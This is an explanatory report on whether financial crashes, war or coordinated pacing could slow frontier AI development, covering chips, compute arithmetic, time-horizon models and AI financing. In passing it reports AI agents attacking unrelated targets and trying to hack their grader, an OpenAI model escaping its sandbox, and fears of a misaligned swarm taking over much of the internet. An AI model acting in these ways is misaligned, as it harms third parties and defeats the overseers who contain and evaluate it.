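# Could social disruption or coordinated restriction halt or slow the development of advanced AI?

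## What does AI development need, and what would it mean to slow or halt it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, from translating a letter to writing software. Most of its recent progress has come from large models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and other data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and a handful of companies develop them.

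Some people expect unrest, a financial crash or a war to stop the development of advanced AI or delay it by much. Others look to agreements between companies and states, and some think nothing can do it. Anything that did would have to affect something developers need: specialised chips, the electricity and buildings to run them, researchers and their methods, or money.

### How developers build a frontier model

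A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and software shifts the weights a little after each error. Developers track the average error, called the loss. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever led to good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Kaplan co-founded Anthropic, a leading American developer.

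The second stage can improve a model a great deal. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports figures that Kaplan published on this. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o1, had practically the same loss after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored 137, less than o1.

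Both stages require an enormous amount of arithmetic. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and the largest runs have passed 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. The computing power for this, or "compute", comes mostly from purpose-built chips.

### The chip supply chain

Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, lead the design of AI chips, but none manufactures its own. Manufacturing starts with printing circuits onto silicon wafers. Printing the finest circuits requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*.

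The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses such machines to make the logic, the part of the chip that calculates. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, estimates that TSMC does about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. The logic needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver, so it sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory. TSMC then joins the logic and memory on a thin silicon layer with very dense wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

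The bottleneck in AI chip production changes from year to year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), it was packaging from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC increased packaging from roughly 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and memory became the bottleneck. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Memory is so scarce that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

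Advanced logic was easier to get. In 2025 the four designers used more than 90 percent of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. Most advanced logic went into phones, computers and networking equipment, so a chip designer that needed more could outbid a phone maker, whereas one short of memory had to wait for a factory. Such bottlenecks ease, given a year or more and a lot of money. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

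If TSMC's wafer lines stopped, finished chips would keep arriving for around four months. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the logic about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Chips already in service would also keep working. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, puts the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million.

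### Electricity, money and ideas

Chips run in data centers, which need large amounts of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP per second. Electricity can become the limit before money does. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected training runs through 2030. Two of its three scenarios implied an unreasonable demand for power, so Epoch AI lowered the investment it had assumed.

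Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year. Spending can keep growing this fast only if customers or investors keep paying more, which is why a financial crash is one of the things that might stop AI development.

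Ideas are the hardest input to measure. Better methods reach the same capability with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress, and 2026 brought evidence of how far it has gone. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26. Some of those models advanced the frontier. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a forum note, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). One reader, Vladimir Nesov, reasonably cautioned in reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded 10^26.

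AI development still depends on chips. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, but 机器之心 reports that he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all consume it. AI models have also begun to do some of the research themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as automating more and more of the process of building their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. To the extent that AI systems do the work of researchers, the supply of researchers also depends on chips.

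### How long a training run takes

A formula connects the size of a run with the chips available for it:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

The last term accounts for chips running below their rated speed in practice, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which laws in California and New York start to classify a model as frontier, would take about 290 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of their peak speed. Together the chips would perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and dividing 10^26 by that rate gives 2.5 × 10^7 seconds.

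The training run would take 29 days with ten times as many chips. It would also take 29 days on the original 10,000 chips if somebody found a method that needs a tenth of the arithmetic. The basic difficulty with restricting chips to slow AI is that training takes proportionally longer with fewer chips, but better methods shorten it again. The original 10,000 chips are also only about one in every 2,000 of the world's frontier AI chips.

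Spending affects the formula through the number and quality of the chips. Epoch AI estimates the compute used in each year's largest training run by multiplying the amount spent on hardware, the FLOP per second that a dollar buys, and the length of the run. On the trend up to 2025, this estimate grew 4.6-fold a year, mostly because spending roughly tripled annually.

### Who builds frontier models, and how far they had come by December 2026

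The leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all American, though Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London. The other main group of developers is in China and includes DeepSeek and Moonshot. They publish many of their models as open-weight, which means anyone with enough chips can download, run and alter them. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he wants the United States to keep its lead.

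In the same essay, Amodei writes that models in 2023 were too weak to act as agents, meaning they couldn't coherently pursue a goal in the world over many steps. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that is just as misaligned with its makers' intentions could take over much of the internet.

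Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 169.9 on the company's index in June 2026, compared with 142.5 for o1. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model at the start of December, scored 179.4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, though Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's only in the public one. Both companies also have stronger unreleased models, and Anthropic's scored 186.3 in November. A restriction on what companies may sell would therefore affect the most capable models only some time after they were built.

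Whether progress is speeding up depends somewhat on the measure. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. Amodei believes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. According to 机器之心, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in November that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but that scores on Epoch AI's index had not accelerated nearly as much.

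### Halt, slowdown and pacing

A halt stops the development of more capable models, while a slowdown reduces the rate of that development. Pacing is a slowdown that companies or governments manage by agreement, and the best-known proposals of 2026 are for pacing. In his September essay, Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for a slowdown in the same paragraph.

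According to Kaplan's summary, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers could slow down by adopting common limits and crossing each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want to keep building smarter AI while limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. Limits like these would slow development if each milestone were eventually reached, and halt it if one never was.

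Claims that something would "stop AI" also need a duration. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Its internal models had gained about ten points on its index between August and November. At that rate, six weeks of progress is about five points, though this is a rough estimate from three models. Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A delay of decades, by contrast, would have to survive several changes of government and a long run of improvements in method, each reducing the number of chips a violator needs.

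The effect of a pause also depends on how many developers it covers and where they are. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 that same month and Opus 5.5 in September. By November, OpenAI itself had GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model with a lower loss. One company's pause did not stop frontier progress for even a season. A stop in one country would face the same problem on a larger scale, because developers elsewhere could continue.

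People disagree widely about whether AI development can be slowed or halted. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", eight months before he called for it to slow down. People who think progress is unstoppable usually point to profit and to rivalry between states, since if one party stops, another will continue. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others. Some go further and consider AI progress fragile because it depends on ever-rising spending and a few factories. Others hold that governments can restrict AI for as long as it depends on scarce chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives technical reasons for this view: frontier AI requires compute,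 large installations are easy to detect, authorities can count and withhold chips but not algorithms, and few companies make or own the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking new chips is feasible today, but warn that as the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks, hidden facilities become too small to find. The training figures that McCandlish disclosed suggest that this decline in compute is well under way.

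## How much would AI progress slow if computing power stopped growing?

A crash, a war, a treaty or a ban on data centers would each slow AI partly by leaving developers with fewer chips than they would otherwise have. How much this shortfall would slow progress depends on how much of that progress comes from chips. The most explicit attempt to quantify this uses a measure called the time horizon.

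METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR times skilled people doing software tasks, gives AI agents the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agents' success rate to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, and agents usually finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours. From 2019 to 2025, the 50 percent time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

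### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. In their model, time horizon depends on the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods:

Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency comes from research, and research needs experiments, which also run on chips:

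yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. When E grows steadily, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times that of E, which takes only months at today's growth rates.

Compute therefore counts twice, once through bigger training runs and once through more experiments. If a company splits its compute between the two in constant proportions, the growth rate of time horizon is simply a constant times the growth rate of compute. Halve one and the other halves too. (The growth rates are logarithmic, so compute that only doubles every year is growing half as fast as compute that quadruples.)

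This result requires F to be a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer built the different sizes in its family with practically the same methods, so compute varies while A stays fixed. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales the points lay close to straight lines over about four orders of magnitude of compute, and a single shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation. This rose to 95 percent after they corrected for the fact that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

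Two families are not much evidence, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive. The lines also flatten somewhat at the top. If that flattening is real, a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress more than the simple model predicts, because each further step would take more compute than the last.

### What slower growth would cost in years

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which its compute grows at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. An AI system that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them would happen after compute growth slows. In a version of the model with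 flattening returns, even a system that completes one-week tasks half the time would arrive seven years late, compared with two years in the simple version.

Going from eight-hour tasks to one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) is a 21-fold increase, or 4.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes 2.6 years, or 5.1 years if compute growth halves.

The seven-month figure is out of date. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend using more tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, but about 131 days since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives a doubling time of four months.

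| Doubling time | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019–2025) | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |

On the newer trend, halving the growth of compute would delay AI's ability to do one-month tasks by about a year and a half instead of two and a half. The newer trend also fits poorly with the model's assumption that time horizons grow at a constant rate. Either compute for research has been growing faster than before, or something outside the model has sped up progress, such as reinforcement learning or AI's own contribution to research.

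The doubling time is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long humans take on the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about five months of progress at the current pace. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that progress from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the past trend may therefore reflect easier progress that models have already made.

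Extrapolating to a month is even riskier. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, it added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that progress remained exponential on some tasks, but that models were weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding.

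The size of a slowdown also depends on how progress is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers whose compute grows at different rates. The gap between them eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test scored from 0 to 100, because the slower developer also approaches 100, but it persists on time horizon, which has no ceiling. A slowdown would therefore only delay AI in acquiring a particular fixed skill, but it could keep the longest and hardest projects out of reach for a very long time.

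### If compute stopped growing altogether

In the simplest form of the model, growth in time horizons eventually stops if compute stops growing. Whitfill and colleagues also sketched a version in which new methods depend on human researchers as well as on experiments. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If hiring continued at that rate, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent in the simplest form. The relation is linear, so stopping the growth of compute would reduce it by about 90 percent. A doubling of time horizons that used to take seven months would then take nearly six years, and the 4.4 doublings from eight-hour to one-month tasks would take about 26 years.

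Progress would take a while to become that slow, since researchers could go on experimenting with the chips they had. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods have been getting about 3.5 times as efficient every year. If doubling the experiments doubles the rate of discovery, the equation with their figure of 0.95 for λ/β implies that efficiency would rise by a nearly constant amount each year instead of multiplying. After two years of frozen compute, methods would be about 3.4 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 12 times at the earlier rate. Time horizons would have grown 1.75-fold, compared with 11-fold if they had kept doubling every seven months.

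These figures are for a developer whose own compute stops growing. A worldwide stop in chip production wouldn't immediately stop the leading companies' compute from growing, because they use only a minority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. For some time they could keep growing by renting or buying chips that others use now. But they may use a much larger share within a few years, and after that their compute can grow only about as fast as total production. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks speeding up production from there would require dramatic economic changes. Compute growth at the frontier may therefore slow even if nobody restricts it.

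### Do methods improve without more chips?

The calculation above depends heavily on the assumption that better methods require ever more experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in pretraining two strong open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute each had taken to develop. Even a cap of eight H100 chips, or one equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them. A quarter of the innovations needed very little total computation, though some of these required many chips for brief tests. Barnett concluded that only very tight caps would slow innovation dramatically.

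*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Earlier research had credited better methods with a 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from small models to see what each contributed, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest appeared to come from two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer, which underlies modern language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 percent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct.

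The history of the Transformer shows how both findings can be right. According to Barnett, its inventors used one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP training run. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Under a cap on compute, researchers could still discover many such ideas, but would get only a small part of the benefit until someone was allowed to use them at scale.

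Neither study establishes how fast methods would improve under a cap. Barnett counted only published successes, leaving out failed experiments and most of the later work of confirming that an idea holds up in large models. The count also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. The compute used for a typical innovation was rising about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median innovation in 2028 would use around 1,000 H100s, so a cap would exclude more of the new ideas than of the old. On the other hand, researchers short of chips would presumably find ways to use less compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their scaling experiments on models with at most 29 million weights, thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and the 88 percent is an extrapolation from those.

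Both studies also leave out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since. Most of Anthropic's training runs in 2026 were relatively small, but its total spending on compute kept growing about fourfold a year, so the size of those runs does not show that methods can improve without more chips. Epoch AI warns that estimates of software progress could be wrong by close to a factor of ten, and that better training data may account for most of that progress.

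Developers with little compute provide some evidence of how much AI progress depends on it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Fogelson and colleagues point out that makers of cheaper open-weight models have still often matched expensive ones within a year. But these developers can learn from published methods and train on the output of stronger models, so their success doesn't show that chips would matter little if everyone's compute stopped growing and there were no leader to copy.

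### Can AI researchers replace chips?

Whitfill and colleagues assume there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do the research and progress keeps accelerating without additional chips. In their main model, experiments are the bottleneck, so adding researchers, whether human or AI, does not speed up progress. Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on this assumption.

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and the team tentatively attributed about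 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the part most relevant to this question, since a shortage of chips for experiments is such a bottleneck.

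Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers, because training compute and experiments contribute as well. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026):

- Better methods are only one of two sources of progress, next to bigger training runs, so methods must improve about two to three times as fast for the total to double.
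- If labour and experiments matter about equally in finding methods, labour must speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times.
- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold by now.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. Other estimates of the speed-up needed to double overall progress are lower. In July, METR (2026) guessed that progress would double once researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast. Anthropic once reported that its model Mythos had made employees four times as productive, but in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four hours for each actual hour.

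Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of that acceleration is due to AI. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. In a model where software progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the extra research compute is counted. Tadepalli takes this as an argument for regulating research compute as well as training runs.

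The labour version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how far AI researchers could make up for missing chips. It assigns labour about two thirds of the weight in finding new methods, and experiments one third. With compute frozen, research labour would have to grow about sixtyfold every year to keep time horizons doubling every seven months. If it grew tenfold a year, which is about the total speed-up that Cotra infers so far, time horizons would double every 12 or 13 months, a little over half the old rate and several times the rate with human hiring alone. Even this estimate is too high, because the formula lets labour replace experiments without limit, and because AI researchers need chips themselves, so a freeze would limit how many of them could work at once.

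AI systems also do some parts of research much better than others. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 25 percent of the time at writing code that serves models to users. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Choosing what to try is a large part of research, and it matters more when experiments are scarce.

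The simple model therefore probably overstates how much a freeze on compute would slow progress. But nobody has yet observed AI speeding up research at a company that had stopped adding chips. The acceleration at Anthropic happened during one of the fastest expansions of compute in the industry's history.

### Why a two-year pause delays AI by less than two years

Banning large training runs would slow AI progress less than stopping the growth of computing power. If chip factories kept working during the ban, developers would end it with far more chips than they had at the start, along with any new ideas they had found. Researchers call this accumulated stock an overhang.

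The equations of Whitfill and colleagues show roughly how large the slowdown would be. If a developer's best model has an eight-hour time horizon and the developer's compute keeps growing about fourfold a year without a pause, the time horizon would reach about 86 hours after two years.

If the ban covers only large training runs, the developer can keep experimenting and improving its methods. When the ban ends, it can immediately start a training run as large as the one it would have started anyway. The lasting delay is roughly the months needed to train and test that model.

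If the ban covers experiments too, the developer ends the two years with 16 times the chips but the same methods. Its first large training run then produces a system with a time horizon of about 28 hours, which the old trend would have reached about a year earlier. This delay shrinks because the developer can now look for the missing ideas with 16 times the compute. In the model, most of the delay disappears within six months. That is surely too quick, since people also need time to plan experiments and build on the results. But Barnett's figures suggest that the initial delay would be shorter than a year, because researchers could have made half of the innovations with eight chips, and a ban on experiments that small would be very hard to enforce.

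A two-year pause delays progress by close to two years only if the stock of chips also stops growing. Even then, the leading companies could later take over chips that others had been using. Companies forbidden to train new models would still want chips to serve existing ones to customers, though they would find it harder to justify fourfold growth. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining in November probably set it back by less than six weeks, unless it also stopped buying chips and running experiments.

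## Would a financial crash or a war stop it?

Developers' computing power has grown so fast mainly because they spend more on it every year. A financial crash would leave them less to spend, and a war could cut off their supply of chips.

### How companies pay for AI in late 2026

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and Google's parent Alphabet planned to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on buildings and equipment, largely data centers and chips, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). For comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense. The projected American AI buildout would take 3.6 percent of national output a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the canal, railway or electrification booms took, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026).

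Until recently the largest cloud companies could pay for all this with the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI found that the capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow was growing only 23 percent. On those trends, capital spending at Alphabet and Meta would not exceed operating cash flow until 2027. It did so at both companies in the third quarter of 2026, and also at Amazon and SpaceX. EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026) reports the five cloud companies' projected shortfall for the whole year. Van Nieuwerburgh puts their spending at more than $800 billion, so cash from operations would still cover nearly nine tenths of it.

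Lenders and shareholders supply the rest, plus somewhat more because companies also want to keep reserves. New debt at the five cloud companies has risen from 9 to 32 percent of capital spending, according to 虎嗅网's *大厂AI竞赛，从技术周期走进资本周期* (2026). Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects such companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

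Technology companies have large financial commitments beyond their bonds and bank loans. The European Central Bank counted more than $4 trillion of commitments that eight of these companies do not yet have to record as debt, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The Federal Reserve, using a different method and covering seven companies, found more than $3 trillion. Typically, a cloud company signs a long lease on a data center that someone else will build, and the builder borrows against the promised rent. Chipmakers also finance some of their customers' purchases, so part of the demand for chips depends on the chipmakers' willingness to lend.

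The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one market had become more likely to spread to others. The Bank said the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. A company that owes twenty years of rent on a data center can't save much by leaving it empty, so the lease keeps computing power in use during a mild downturn, but it could bankrupt the company in a severe one.

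### The sell-off of October and November

AI shares began to fall at the end of October, when the companies published their spending plans. On November 5, two days after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centers, the S&P 500 index fell 4.4 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction (Stanciuc 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Two weeks later the Nasdaq had its worst week since 2020. It lost 10 percent, or more than $4 trillion (Croucher 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). Part of that loss came from the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a personal scandal that had little to do with AI's prospects. The board reinstated him the following Monday and prices partly recovered, but the Nasdaq fell again on December 4, by nearly 2 percent.

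The companies' share prices fell, but they kept building and barely changed their spending plans. The analyst Dan Ives now expects growth in capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029, but still expects a total above $1 trillion in 2027, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. Forecasts compiled by S&P Global and published in December put the five cloud companies' spending from 2026 to 2030 at $5.8 trillion, up from $5.3 trillion in August. 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026) adds that after the October results, analysts raised their spending forecasts for 2026 to 2028 by $189 billion but their cash flow forecasts by only $102 billion. The companies also became more dependent on lenders.

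An earlier, larger fall in share prices did no visible harm to AI development. Nvidia lost about two thirds of its value between November 2021 and October 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 during that decline, in August 2022.

### What a crash would cut first

Companies that depend on borrowing would have to cut back first. They include the "neoclouds", young firms that borrow heavily to build data centers and rent them out. CoreWeave, one of the largest, was heading for an 18 percent loss over two days in early November. Oracle pays 7 to 8 percent interest on its bonds, while Alphabet pays 2.5 to 3.5 percent, so a rise in interest rates that would hardly affect Alphabet could end Oracle's expansion. Companies would cancel projects they hadn't started building before half-finished ones.

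A crash might also change what AI developers work on. The forum essay *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that in a long bear market investors would demand profits, and developers would move people from research to products such as customer service agents, because an AI researcher earns nothing until it works. One reader replied that Google had just become a leader in AI while running a hugely profitable business, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could turn to Microsoft and Amazon for support. The essay's argument has also weakened since 2025, because AI that writes software is now a product and the same ability speeds up AI research.

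AI chips would still be usable after a financial crash. Five cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and they are among the companies most likely to survive a crash. If a specialist AI cloud company failed, its creditors would sell or rent out its chips, probably cheaply. If customers used less AI, companies could use the idle chips for research. Trained staff would mostly stay in the field, perhaps at lower pay. Some companies also have large cash reserves. Alibaba held about 475 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments in June 2026, and still raised HK$80 billion for AI by selling shares.

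### How much a crash would slow progress

Before the current boom in borrowing, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that a crash in AI stocks would modestly delay transformative AI, perhaps by a couple of years if prices halved. He reasoned that the big cloud companies could keep investing because they earn steady revenue from other businesses. He later conceded that this had become less true, since spending is now far higher relative to revenue and debt pays for more of it. But he added that past investment has "baked in" much of the growth in compute, so spending cuts made today might not affect developers for a couple of years.

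The proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much a spending freeze would slow progress. Suppose a developer's compute grows fourfold a year until its spending freezes, and then only 1.4-fold a year as each dollar buys more computing power. Progress would fall to 24 percent of its former rate (log 1.4 / log 4).

Both rates need updating. Spending at the cloud companies, OpenAI and Anthropic grows at the rates in the table below, before any gain from cheaper hardware, so multiplying each by 1.4 gives the growth of compute before a freeze:

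| Whose spending freezes | Yearly growth of spending before | Yearly growth of compute before | Progress after, as a share of the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five cloud companies | 1.7× | 2.4× | 39% |
| OpenAI | 3× | 4.2× | 23% |
| Anthropic | 4× | 5.6× | 20% |

The 1.4 figure may be too high while memory is scarce. At 1.3, the last column would be 33, 19 and 16 percent. But a crash would probably end the scarcity and lower prices.

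A loss of credit would slow progress less than a freeze. If nobody would lend to the five cloud companies or buy their shares, they could still spend their operating cash. They would cut this year's spending by about 12 percent and then increase it by 23 percent a year, which would leave progress at about 63 percent of the old rate. This estimate is optimistic, because a recession would also reduce advertising revenue, and because some of the cash comes from AI developers who pay their cloud bills with investors' money.

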